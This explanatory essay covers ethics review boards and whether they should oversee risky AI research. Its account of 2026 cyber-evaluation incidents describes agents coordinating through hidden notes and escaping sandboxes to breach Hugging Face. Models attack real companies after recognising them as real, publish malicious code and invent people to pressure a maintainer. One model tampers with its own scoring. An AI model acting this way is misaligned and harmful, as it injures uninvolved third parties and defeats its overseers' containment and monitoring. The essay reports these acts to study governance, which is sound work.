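# Who should sit on the bodies that review risky AI research

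## What does a research ethics committee do, and how did it get its members?

A research ethics committee must approve a study on human beings before the study begins. In the United States it is called an institutional review board, or IRB, and most universities and teaching hospitals rely on at least one. Its members read the researcher's plan, consider what could happen to the participants, and approve the plan, ask for changes or reject it. Their authority comes mainly from the Common Rule, a 1991 federal regulation that more than a dozen departments and agencies share.

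Some AI experiments raise a similar need. A developer may switch off a model's safeguards to find out whether the model can break into computers, and a mistake in that test can affect people who never heard of it. The Common Rule doesn't require the developer to ask a committee first. Some scholars have called on AI companies to set up their own IRBs. Whether that would help depends on what these committees do and who sits on them, and both have changed a good deal since the first ones met in the 1950s.

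### One study, from submission to renewal

Suppose a university psychologist has a federal grant to test whether a month of nightly conversations with a chatbot eases depression in adults. The psychologist sends the IRB's office a protocol (the written plan of the study), the consent form, the recruitment advertisement and the questionnaires. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects*, which contains the Common Rule, requires the university to certify to the funding agency that an IRB has reviewed and approved the study. The research, including recruitment, may not begin until the agency has that certification.

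The office's staff then decide how much scrutiny the study needs. An anonymous survey about chatbot habits would be exempt, so the researcher could go ahead once the staff had checked that it fits one of the categories in the rule. Many brief, harmless experiments on adults who agree in advance are exempt too. In expedited review, the chair or one or more experienced members read the file without a meeting. This is open to studies on a government list that carry no more than minimal risk, and to minor changes in approved research. Risk is minimal if the probability and size of the expected harm or discomfort are no greater than what people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. A member doing expedited review can approve a study, but only the full board, at a meeting, can reject one. The depression study would probably go to the full board, since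 its participants are ill and will be alone with the chatbot at night.

At the meeting, the members apply the criteria in section 46.111 of the rule. They must find that the design keeps risks as low as sound research allows, and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefit to participants and the importance of the knowledge. Recruitment must be fair, consent must be informed, and privacy must be protected. In practice, the members ask the psychologist who reads the transcripts, how soon somebody will respond if a participant writes about suicide at three in the morning, and whether participants keep their ordinary treatment. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) explains that the board could waive consent only if the research poses no more than minimal risk, the waiver does not harm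 the subjects' rights and welfare, and the study would be impracticable without it.

Boards rarely approve or refuse a study outright, the sociologist Laura Stark said in an interview with Rubenstein (2012), *5 Questions With . . . Laura Stark on Human-Subject Regulations*. She estimated that they approve a study with modifications about 95 percent of the time. This is one scholar's estimate, not a national count, but it suggests that a board's influence lies mostly in the conditions it attaches. Stark observed three boards that had no contact with one another and found that they reached decisions in remarkably similar ways. Members each tried to persuade the others from their own field of expertise, and the group worked toward consensus even though approval legally requires only a majority of the members present. If boards generally decide this way, the choice of members largely determines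 which arguments a board hears.

University officials may block a study that the board has approved, but they may not overrule a rejection. Once the study starts, the psychologist must get the board's approval before changing the plan, unless the change is needed immediately to protect a participant. The board reviews the study again at least once a year, along with any reports of complaints and injuries, and can suspend it if participants suffer unexpected serious harm. Since the latest revision of the rule, boards can generally skip this continuing review for studies that qualified for expedited review and for those in which only data analysis remains.

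### Who judged, from 1953 to 2018

Training manuals for IRBs trace modern research ethics to the Nuremberg Code, the principles that American judges set out in 1947 when they convicted Nazi doctors of experimenting on prisoners. Stark told Rubenstein that she took up the subject partly because historians disagreed, saying the code had very little effect on American medical research. In *Behind Closed Doors*, she instead traces modern research ethics to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research agency, where scientists and administrators wrote rules for a new research hospital, the Clinical Center. The hospital housed healthy volunteers as well as patients. The early volunteers were Brethren and Mennonite objectors to the Korean War, who did their service by living there and taking part in experiments.

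The Clinical Center's policy of 17 November 1953, preserved with NIH's *Organization, Functions and Authority of the Medical Board of the Clinical Center* (1953), left most research to the judgment of the scientist in charge. Investigators needed "group consideration" only for a procedure that was unestablished, nonstandard or unusually hazardous, and they were responsible for pointing this out. Hazard covered danger to the subject's life or health, and to a patient's chance of recovery when doctors withheld or delayed an established treatment. A committee in each institute then recommended approval (with or without changes), rejection, or referral to the hospital's Medical Board.

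Practically everyone in this arrangement was a colleague of the researchers. The Medical Board consisted of representatives of the institutes, hospital officials, and six others from panels that those same people had nominated. Its research committee could call in consultants from outside NIH to add experience of the problem at hand, but the policy did not provide for a lawyer, a minister or a former patient. That made sense because the committees had to decide whether a medical risk had a good medical reason. The patient's protection was consent. Before an unusually hazardous procedure, the patient had to sign a statement showing that they understood the dangers.

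In February 1966 the Surgeon General, who headed the Public Health Service, extended committee review to the rest of the country. Any university or hospital that wanted the Service's money for research on people now had to have a committee approve the work first. The reviewers were still insiders, because the order called for a committee of the investigator's "institutional associates". But review no longer depended on whether the investigator considered a procedure unusual.

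Four months later Henry Beecher, an anesthesiologist at Harvard, published "Ethics and Clinical Research" in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The paper described 22 studies from respected hospitals and medical schools that had put patients at risk, in many cases without their knowledge. Beecher did not ask for outsiders on committees, and he considered a conscientious and compassionate investigator the more reliable safeguard. His own examples made that hard to believe, because the investigators were successful members of the profession surrounded by colleagues.

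The Tuskegee study did more than any article to discredit review by colleagues. Starting in 1932, the Public Health Service followed several hundred Black men with syphilis in Alabama. Federal researchers denied them treatment to study the natural progression of the disease, according to a passage from the American Medical Association's ethics journal quoted in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026). NIH was part of the same Service, and its 1953 policy listed withheld treatment as a hazard that called for group review, but the policy applied only to the Clinical Center. In 1969, after an employee named Peter Buxtun complained, the agency now called the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked a panel of medical experts about the study, and the panel advised continuing it. The study ended only after Buxtun went to the press and the Associated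 Press reported on it in July 1972.

After that, the government no longer left the judgment entirely to the researcher's peers. On 30 May 1974, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare issued regulations that required committees to have at least five members, who could not all come from the institution itself or from a single profession. According to the National Academies' *Tracing Changes in Regulatory Language*, this first version exempted none of the research it covered. The National Research Act, which became law on 12 July, made review boards a statutory condition of federal health research grants and created a national commission to work out the ethics behind them. Congress allowed no more than five of the commission's eleven members to be people who had done research on human subjects.

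In its 1978 report on the boards (Federal Register, 1978), the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects called their review the "primary mechanism" for protecting the rights of human subjects. The commission's *The Belmont Report* (1979), published the following April, set out three principles that American boards still use. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves and protecting those whose capacity to decide is limited, and it is the basis for requiring informed consent. Beneficence means avoiding harm and seeking the best balance of benefit over risk. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who enjoys its results, and Tuskegee was the obvious violation. Physicians have no special authority over questions of consent and fairness, which is probably the best argument for giving seats to people from outside medicine.

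The regulations of January 1981 extended that reasoning slightly by requiring each board to have a member whose main concerns were outside science, such as a lawyer, an ethicist or a member of the clergy, and a member with no other tie to the institution. They also introduced exemptions and expedited review.

The movement toward outsiders more or less stopped there. In 1991 fifteen other departments and agencies adopted the text, which made it the Common Rule, and it governed a growing amount of social science over the objections of many social scientists. The next big revision, published in January 2017 and generally in force from January 2019, is usually known as the 2018 Common Rule. According to the Congressional Research Service, the revision was a response to health research shifting from dealing with patients directly to analyzing stored data and specimens. It allowed people to give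 "broad consent" to studies that nobody had yet planned, and it required most studies that run at several American institutions to use a single board. It did not raise the minimum number of outsiders, and it may even have moved the outsider further away from some participants, since the single board may sit in another state.

### The seats that the rule requires

The current membership rule, section 46.107 in the Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB membership* (2020), requires a board to have at least five members with varied backgrounds. At least one must be concerned primarily with science and at least one primarily with nonscientific areas. At least one must have no other affiliation with the institution and no close relative there. Together, the members need enough experience and expertise to judge the kinds of research the institution commonly does, knowledge of the relevant law and professional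 standards, and some sensitivity to community attitudes. If the board often reviews research on people who are easily pressured, such as children or prisoners, the institution should consider adding someone who has worked with them.

A member with a conflicting interest in a project may answer the board's questions about it but may not take part in the review. When the board lacks knowledge of a special area, it can invite an expert, who has no vote. The rule therefore lets a board get advice on an unfamiliar technology, though the members who vote may not understand it themselves.

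Nothing in the wording of these minimums prevents one person from being both the nonscientist and the unaffiliated member, so a board of five can lawfully have one outsider and four insiders. *Who, exactly, needs to be in attendance*, from the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences, explains that a meeting needs a majority of the members, including a nonscientist, and that the chair doesn't have to come. The unaffiliated member can therefore be absent if another nonscientist attends. On a board of five, three people can hold a meeting and two of them can approve a study. Institutions usually choose to have bigger boards, and the Arkansas committees each have substantially more than five members, but the rules don't require this.

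Guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) defines "scientist" more narrowly than an AI researcher might expect. Members count as scientists if their training, background and occupation would incline them to see research from within a biomedical or behavioral discipline. Read literally, this would probably make a machine-learning engineer a nonscientist. An IRB could then fill its nonscientific seat with an engineer and have no member who speaks for the general public.

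British rules set a higher minimum for lay membership. The United Kingdom's 2004 regulations for clinical trials of medicines capped a research ethics committee at 18 members and reserved at least a third of the seats for lay members. At least half of those lay members had to be people who had never been health professionals or helped to run clinical research. A full committee of 18 therefore had at least six lay members, including at least three with no such experience. The British committees that review health research also belong to a national service, not to the university or company whose study they are reviewing, so their independence from the applicant does not depend on a single member. An American institution could choose the same proportions for its board, since few rules would prevent it, but no rule requires them.

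### Why most AI experiments never reach an IRB

In a different experiment, an AI company might test whether an unreleased model, with its safeguards removed and access to a command line, can break into a simulated corporate network. This is a capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do. It could go badly wrong if the simulation is connected to the real internet, but the company has no duty to show the plan to an IRB, for several separate reasons.

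The Common Rule applies to research that a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, so a company that pays for its own tests is normally outside it. The Food and Drug Administration has its own ethics review rules for trials of medical products, which apply whoever is paying, and a company may also ask for review voluntarily. Even with federal money involved, the activity has to be "research", meaning a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A developer could argue that a test to decide whether one product is ready to ship doesn't meet that definition. The definition also expressly excludes tests that a government agency runs as part of an authorized national security operation.

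The definition of a human subject is the larger obstacle. A human subject is a living individual about whom an investigator obtains information or specimens through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information or specimens the investigator obtains, uses, studies, analyzes or generates. The words "about whom" are important because the company in the break-in test is studying a model. If the model gets out of the simulation and disables a hospital's servers, the patients suffer, but the company never set out to learn anything about them. They are third parties, affected by the experiment without running it or agreeing to take part, so in law the experiment had no human subjects.

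Much of the work of building a model falls outside committee review for a related reason. The rules cover information only if it is private and the investigator can readily tell whose it is, so training a model on medical records without names or other identifiers generally needs no approval. The Congressional Research Service says policymakers may want to consider whether current protections suffice when researchers use private information to develop AI, and notes that AI is making it easier to put names back on supposedly anonymous data. Federal agencies must reexamine what "identifiable" means at least every four years, so this limit on review could change without a new regulation, more easily than the position of bystanders could.

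In *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, a federal body called the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP) recommended that IRBs identify and seek to minimize risks to living people whom a study is likely to expose to harm, even if those people do not meet the definition of a subject. It acknowledged the complaint that boards already overreach, but said they should not ignore such risks, since they have relevant expertise. The advice is not binding, and it covers only what a board should do "during the process of IRB review". It would therefore help the housemates of the participants in the depression study, but it would not apply to the break-in test, which has no participants and so never starts that process. For bystanders to risky work on microbes, the United States relies on a separate kind of body, the biosafety committee.

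Even if an AI experiment did come before a board, a clause in section 46.111(a)(2) would limit what the board could consider. In weighing risks and benefits, "the IRB should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained". The example in the clause is the effect of research on public policy, which suggests that the drafters wanted to keep a board from blocking a study because its findings might help the side the board opposed in a political argument. That is a reasonable worry about a committee that can stop research, but the clause is narrower than the Belmont Report, in which the commission accepted that a study's risks and benefits can fall on society at large as well as on its subjects.

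Under the clause, a board reviewing AI research could still consider harm from the experiment itself, for example by asking whether the simulated network is really isolated, but it could not consider harm from later use of the results. Suppose the company discovers a cheap way to make any model write working attack software and plans to publish the method. The main danger is what readers will do with it, and a board that followed the rule would have to leave that danger out of its assessment.

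Boards do review AI research when people take part in it. The chatbot study of depression would go to an IRB, as would a federally funded trial that pays volunteers to argue with a persuasive model. Oddly, this means a university may spend weeks on the consent form for a study of forty volunteers, while a test that could disrupt a hospital needs no outside approval. Habit reinforces this division, since ethics review is common in medicine and the social sciences but rare in computer science.

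The next revision of the Common Rule seems unlikely to change this. In its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026*, HHS said it was considering clearer terminology, more exemptions for low-risk research, and more flexibility over trivial changes to a protocol. The Association of Public and Land-grant Universities' *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026) lists the plan at the proposed-rule stage, and according to Gill, the department had not published a text by 20 September 2026. All of the announced examples would reduce boards' work on studies they already cover, and none concerns research that endangers people who are not its subjects.

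## What harm can an AI experiment do, and who approved the tests that went wrong in 2026?

The break-in test in the previous section was hypothetical. In 2026 three organizations ran real tests much like it, and in each case AI models attacked computers or people outside the experiment. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, were testing their own models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the British government, was testing seven models, including some from both companies. All three have since described at length what the models did, but they have published much less about who decided beforehand that the tests were safe enough to run.

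### Five kinds of risky experiment

The 2026 incidents all happened during capability evaluations with safeguards switched off. Developers release their models with classifiers, which are filters that detect and block prohibited uses such as writing malware. Evaluators turn the filters off to learn what the model itself can do, since a blocked request would show only that the filter works. If containment fails, the model can harm anyone it can reach. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), cyber tests also favor persistence and ingenuity in getting around obstacles, and evaluators run them many thousands of times. Even rare misbehavior will therefore eventually appear.

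Researchers also train models to have a bad trait in order to study it. In the same post, Anthropic described training a model on 80 flawed tasks that a model could pass, or already had passed, by cheating. The resulting model tried to break out of its test environment, tampered with its own scoring, and gave advice on making bioweapons when that would satisfy a grader. It had no real system to attack, because all of this took place in a simulation where another language model made up the result of every action. The experiment suggests that researchers can study a dangerous trait fairly safely if they never connect the model to a real system, though somebody could still connect it later or steal it.

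Persuasion trials put their participants at risk. In December 2025 AISI published a study in *Science* that used large experiments to measure how conversational AI changes people's minds. A participant in such a trial could leave with a false belief, or with a political opinion that the AI persuaded them to adopt. Persuasion trials are the only experiments on the list that ethics committees are used to reviewing.

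An automated search for dangerous knowledge is hazardous because of what it may find. A developer might set thousands of agents to look for a flaw in an encryption method that banks rely on. If they found one, anyone who learned of it could exploit it, even if the agents had never left their test environment. OpenAI faced a milder case in 2026, when its agents discovered unknown weaknesses in a widely sold software product and the company had to report them to the maker. A flaw in an encryption method would be much harder to repair, because the method may be built into thousands of products.

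The fifth kind, heavy internal use of unreleased models, hardly looks like an experiment. For months before a new model's public release, employees use it to write code, run studies and help build the next model. This work often has no protocol or end date, so there is no obvious moment to ask for approval. Anthropic wrote that by April 2026 it was using autonomous agents at a scale that its traditional access controls and monitoring were not designed for. An agent that goes wrong in this setting is already close to the company's code, passwords and future models.

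### OpenAI restarted its tests four days before the break-in

OpenAI's incident began with ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in software. The company ran it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, without direct internet access. In its technical report, OpenAI identified two models in the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype. The company has since released GPT-5.6 Sol. It never intended to release the prototype, which did most of the damage.

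Warning signs appeared well before July. In May, agents in training runs found that they could leave notes for one another in a shared software store inside the research environment. By 26 May some agents had used the store to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed instances of both the notes and the forbidden access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents' traffic then knocked out the store on 4 July, and while repairing it, responders discovered that the agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it knew about and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. The company says its incident-response leaders did not understand at that point how significant the agents' communication was.

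Agents reached the internet again the next day by another route. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Outside investigators identified about 1,200 agents that had used the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI did not know its models were involved when Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, and got in touch as a customer worried about its own data. It found evidence of their involvement on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

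OpenAI calls the test routine. It says its controls balanced security against usefulness, based on how it understood the threat at the time, and that their strictness varied with the work. It does not say who struck that balance, whether anyone outside the research team looked at the plan, or who agreed to the restart on 7 July. The company mentions its internal safety committees only as reviewers of the investigation and the repairs. As Forlini noted, OpenAI also left out the prompt it gave the agents, so outsiders can't tell whether the instructions set any limits.

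### Anthropic did not know its tests were online

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which its Claude models got into the systems of real organizations. The earliest incident dated from April. Irregular, an outside company, had built the test environments. The prompt stated that the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

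In one test, the fictional company that the model was supposed to attack had the same name as a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of its data. The model recognized each time that the target was real and continued anyway. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the company was real. Anthropic could contact two of the three victims at first, and neither had noticed anything.

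Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) later added a fourth case, from January 2026, which the first search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. OpenAI wrote that Irregular notified it on 29 July of an incident involving OpenAI's models in similar exercises. The two competing developers had relied on the same supplier, so a board at either one would have seen only part of the problem. Meta also disclosed hacking by its models during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

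Anthropic's July disclosure doesn't name who approved the tests or describe any risk review. The company comes closest to an explanation when it remarks that a test containing only fictional scenarios may appear to be low-risk. Probably nobody weighed the danger to outsiders, because everyone involved thought the tests couldn't reach any.

### AISI gave its agents the internet on purpose

AISI ran its challenge 122 times between 25 and 28 July while comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions beyond the permitted scope, spread over 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Mythos 5 exceeded that scope in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

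In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and shut down the tests within about an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that only human vigilance had prevented harm in several cases.

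AISI had given the agents internet access, so they didn't have to escape from anything. The access was meant to let them download tools and work under the conditions a human attacker would have. AISI has been more candid than the companies about this decision. It wrote that the risk "was judged to be acceptable" for earlier generations of models, and that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models improved. The wording leaves out who made the judgment and when, and AISI's published summary doesn't say what would have caused anyone to reopen it.

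Two announcements on 21 July were good reasons to reopen it that week. AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. AISI began its runs, with internet access open, four days later.

### What each body requires now

All three organizations paused some of their tests and then wrote stricter conditions for running them.

| | Internet access | Before a run | During a run |
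|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High-risk work gets at most a cached service for specific needs; other research may use the service case by case | Models return to use one workload at a time, subject to review and other controls | If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they should pause the work |
| Anthropic | None by default in cyber tests; exceptions depend on whether testers can reliably detect and halt a run that oversteps | Testers check that the sandbox is sealed, have the model try to escape it, and confirm that the tasks are solvable | A monitor alerts a person and ends any run that leaves its stated scope |
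| AISI | Staff must actively justify it | Staff check that tasks are correctly specified and solvable by the intended route | A live monitor can flag or block actions |

Anthropic asked every outside organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to its conditions, which it says it also follows internally. One condition is that prompts should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than claim that there is no internet, because that false claim had given the models a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. When an outside tester needs a connection, Anthropic takes part in the decision, which adds a second organization, though one with its own interest in getting the model tested.

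The company had already tried something like formal approval for its training tasks. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month, flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks in use for faults, and required each repaired task to pass a new certification. Human reviewers still let some bad tasks through because they dismissed the automated warnings as false alarms. A review board may not fix the problem either, since these reviewers had the relevant expertise and a specific warning.

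OpenAI's plan is less settled on who decides. The company promises to clarify who may pause or end an activity after an incident and who approves its return, which implies that this was not clear enough in July. OpenAI does not say who grants internet access case by case. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, then announced on 1 October in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had supported AISI's changes, which the institute said were also meant to improve how it makes decisions about risk.

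### Which failures could a reviewer have caught?

A reviewer would have had the best chance of catching the problem at AISI, by asking whether the agents needed the internet. The agents needed to download tools, which requires far less access than being able to reach every website and person online. AISI says it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. A reviewer who asked why this test was different would have made the researchers justify the exception or drop it.

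That depends on having a reviewer who would think to ask. AISI described open access and disabled filters as common practice in the field, so a board made up only of people who run such tests might have approved the plan without much discussion. A volunteer who maintains open-source software would have been more likely to object.

Asking whether the tasks could be solved would also have helped. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 problems, and the experts who built the test had suspected that some were impossible. Those unsolved problems made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI had also allowed some agents far more reasoning than its public products do, and agents that worked longer were more likely to look for a way out. A reviewer who knows nothing about software can still ask what an agent will do if it can reason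 at great length but has no legitimate way to succeed. The remedy is less obvious, because finding the limit of a model's ability requires problems that no model has solved yet. The review board might settle for capping the agent's effort, or for ending the run when the agent starts probing its surroundings.

AISI's faulty tasks would have been harder to spot from a written plan, because someone would have had to work through them to find the mistakes. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the permitted scope. Agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed.

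OpenAI's handling of its alerts is the strongest evidence for a review board. On 27 June the on-call staff made a decision that greatly affected another company. A review board that received reports and approved changes, as an ethics committee does, would have heard about the June alert, and again in early July that agents had taken over part of the research environment. The review board might have made the same mistake, since it would have relied on responders who did not see what the message board meant. But people who were not trying to finish a test would have had to decide on the 7 July restart.

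AISI's earlier judgment became outdated because the models changed. Ethics committees usually renew approvals yearly, which would not have been often enough for AISI, since new models are released every few months. An approval that expired whenever a substantially more capable model was added to the test would work better.

Asking whether the tests were isolated from the internet would not have revealed Anthropic's open connection, because both Anthropic and Irregular would have said yes in good faith. An engineer had to try the connection. A board could have insisted on seeing the result, but only if its members knew that a protocol can describe tests as isolated without anyone having checked. The clash of company names was easier to catch. Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it believed at the time that the name matched no real entity, and it attributes the error to human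 oversight. Looking up a name takes a minute and no expertise, although a board that approves a whole program of tests is unlikely to read every fictional scenario in it.

No reviewer could have predicted the specific weaknesses that OpenAI's agents used to escape their sandbox, because even the software's maker didn't know about them. But reviewers could reasonably have asked what would happen if the sandbox failed, since AISI had introduced a benchmark in March 2026 for measuring whether agents can break out of sandboxes.

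Mythos 5's behavior was harder to foresee, and AISI says that its extent and severity surprised the institute. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the test was replayed in simulation, the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A board that accepted a model's assurances as evidence of safety would have been misled.

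### Outside oversight or better engineering?

Hugging Face did not agree to take part in OpenAI's test, nor did the open-source maintainer agree to take part in AISI's. Simon Blanchette, a lecturer at McGill University, argues in *OpenAI safety test exposes gaps in AI governance* (McGill, 2026) that safety evaluations can transfer risk to third parties who never consented. Medical research relies heavily on consent to protect people, but these tests can't, because nobody knows beforehand who the third parties will be. Somebody has to weigh the risk on their behalf, and Blanchette does not think companies alone should design the tests, judge the failures and determine the consequences.

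Helen Toner, who directs a policy research center at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, made a wider argument in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026): AI policy focuses on the release of models and misses their use inside companies. The White House had recently begun to require, in practice, that developers test their most advanced models before releasing them widely. Such a check comes too late if a model can do damage while the company is still testing it. OpenAI's later report strengthened the argument, because a model that nobody intends to release would never reach a release check. The public learned of the break-in only because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it, and Toner wrote that none of the policies then in place for managing frontier risks would have required them to.

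Toner compares AI companies with banks, chemical plants, and laboratories that handle deadly pathogens, all of which face oversight of what happens inside them. The proposal starts with running companies' pre-release tests regularly, perhaps every quarter, on their best internal models. Later steps could include examiners who work inside the companies, as bank regulators do, and a duty to report incidents. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI agreed that risks now emerge earlier, during development, but said it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

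This is a good argument for looking inside the companies, but a weaker one for a board that approves experiments, because examiners and reporting duties could exist without such a board. Quarterly tests of the most capable internal models would also mean more capability evaluations, the kind of experiment that went wrong in July. Toner does not discuss this consequence, but if governments adopt the proposal, the safety of the tests themselves will matter more.

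Security engineers have a simpler answer, that the organizations should have contained their models properly. The programmer Willison (2026) was surprised that AISI had run its agents without any network sandboxing. With the filters off as well, Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets. In July Anthropic similarly described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its makers intend. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Containment also has the advantage that nobody needs to predict what a model will do. AISI (2026) wrote in October that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

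By the end of August, Anthropic blamed not only its engineering but also two faults in its models, a habit of explaining away evidence that their targets were real and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. AISI likewise concluded that alignment failures had contributed to its incident. Those findings matter for training, but they don't much weaken the engineers' case, since a sealed sandbox would have stopped a badly behaved model too.

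Most of the missing precautions were already known. AISI had finer network controls and used them in its other evaluations. OpenAI's security tool worked on 27 June, and people decided to let the run continue. In both cases, somebody inside the organization accepted the risk, and nobody there represented the people who would bear it. Better engineering would have prevented most of what happened in 2026, but an organization still has to decide that a test is dangerous enough to need it.

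Containment also does little to make some of the other experiments safer. A persuasion trial deliberately exposes its participants to attempts to persuade them, and even a perfect sandbox can't protect against an encryption flaw once researchers have published it.

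## Do committee members understand the research they judge?

A review board could have challenged the decisions behind the 2026 incidents only if its members had understood what they were reading. Researchers in many fields complain that ethics committees lack this understanding and so approve dangerous plans and delay harmless ones. The complaint is hard to test because few people have studied how review affects the participants it should protect. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* covered 198 papers on ethics review, of which 147 assessed administrative processes and only seven studied research participants. The evidence about members' understanding is mostly indirect. It comes from comparing their decisions, recording their meetings and interviewing people who deal with them.

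### One protocol, many committees

Committees that understand a study equally well and read the rules the same way should treat it similarly. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green et al., 2006) describes one team's attempt to get the same study approved at 43 primary care clinics of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The team had designed the study to qualify for expedited review, but only ten sites gave it that, while 31 sent it to the full board. One site exempted it, which the rules did not allow, and one rejected it as too risky. Twelve sites asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them.

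Observational studies in primary care are familiar to hospital boards, so a shortage of specialists probably doesn't explain these differences. The boards disagreed about how dangerous an ordinary study was and what the regulations required. Stark had found that separate boards deliberate in very similar ways, but evidently they can still reach different results.

Other boards have agreed completely. In *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, a team submitted one standardized protocol to 14 hospitals. Thirteen reviewed it independently, one accepted another institution's approval, and none asked for changes to the protocol or the consent form. The protocol may have been easy to approve. Agreement also doesn't prove understanding, since several boards can overlook the same danger.

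Some of the variation comes from vague regulations. For example, boards must report unexpected problems promptly, which could mean 24 hours at one institution, five business days at another and ten calendar days at a third, according to *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research*. In Relias Media's *Do IRB meetings follow the Common Rule?*, Robert Klitzman, a psychiatrist at Columbia University who has interviewed dozens of board leaders and members, proposed that a federal office or professional body write shared guidelines for interpreting the rules. Such guidelines could settle what "promptly" means, but they would be less help in deciding whether an AI agent needs internet access, because that depends on the test.

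### What members discuss, and who speaks

Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues (2012), in *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule?*, recorded 20 meetings at ten leading American medical centers between 2006 and 2009, in which boards reviewed 104 studies. For each study, the researchers read the application and noted which of the Common Rule's criteria were relevant but inadequately addressed. They then checked whether the board had raised them.

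| Criterion the application left open | Number of reviews | Board did not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Fair selection of participants | 52 | 31 (60%) |
| Comparison of risk and benefit | 91 | 52 (57%) |
| Monitoring of data for safety | 59 | 32 (54%) |
| Privacy and confidentiality | 52 | 13 (25%) |
| Minimizing risk | 82 | 17 (21%) |
| Protection of vulnerable people | 55 | 7 (13%) |

Informed consent got far more attention. The boards discussed it in 102 of the 104 reviews, and in 92 they questioned the consent arrangements or asked for changes.

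*Institutional Review Board Assessment* points out that members may say little about a proposal because it is conventional. That explanation is weaker here because Lidz and colleagues counted only the points that an application had failed to settle. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* cites the same recordings as a reason to doubt that members know the standards they are supposed to apply. It also notes that the boards often criticized a study's design and asked for changes to it, so members were willing to question the science. Another possible explanation is that consent forms are short and written in ordinary language, so any member can improve them.

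Boards with these habits would struggle to review a capability evaluation, which has no consent form. A board reviewing a break-in test would mainly need to weigh its risks against its benefits and ask who will monitor it. The medical boards skipped each of these points more than half the time.

Most members also say little. In *The silent majority*, Candilis, Lidz and colleagues studied boards at eight of the 25 medical centers with the most NIH funding. They found that the chair and the primary reviewer assigned to a study contributed substantially, while the other members contributed very little. They concluded that smaller boards might do the job equally well.

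If one assigned reviewer does most of the talking, the board understands a study about as well as that person does. A security engineer on the board may contribute almost nothing to the review of a cyber test if the chair has assigned it to a cardiologist. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* recommends checking whether the members at a meeting suit the studies on its agenda, and whether some people consistently take no part in the discussion. Boards could learn this from their minutes, or by asking members whether the others listen to them.

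### Lay members and how boards find them

Federal rules give little guidance on who should serve as a review board's nonscientist and unaffiliated members. For *Institutional Review Board Community Members*, Klitzman interviewed 46 chairs, administrators and members from 34 American institutions, and many of them were also unsure who should fill these roles. They usually called the people who did "community members", although these were often retired professionals who did not particularly represent the community. One was a malpractice lawyer and another a retired director of research. A third had been the board's administrator and then its chair, and stayed on as a community member while managing the office of a company whose studies the board reviewed. Few of the 46 interviewees were lay members, so the interviews mostly show how colleagues saw lay members.

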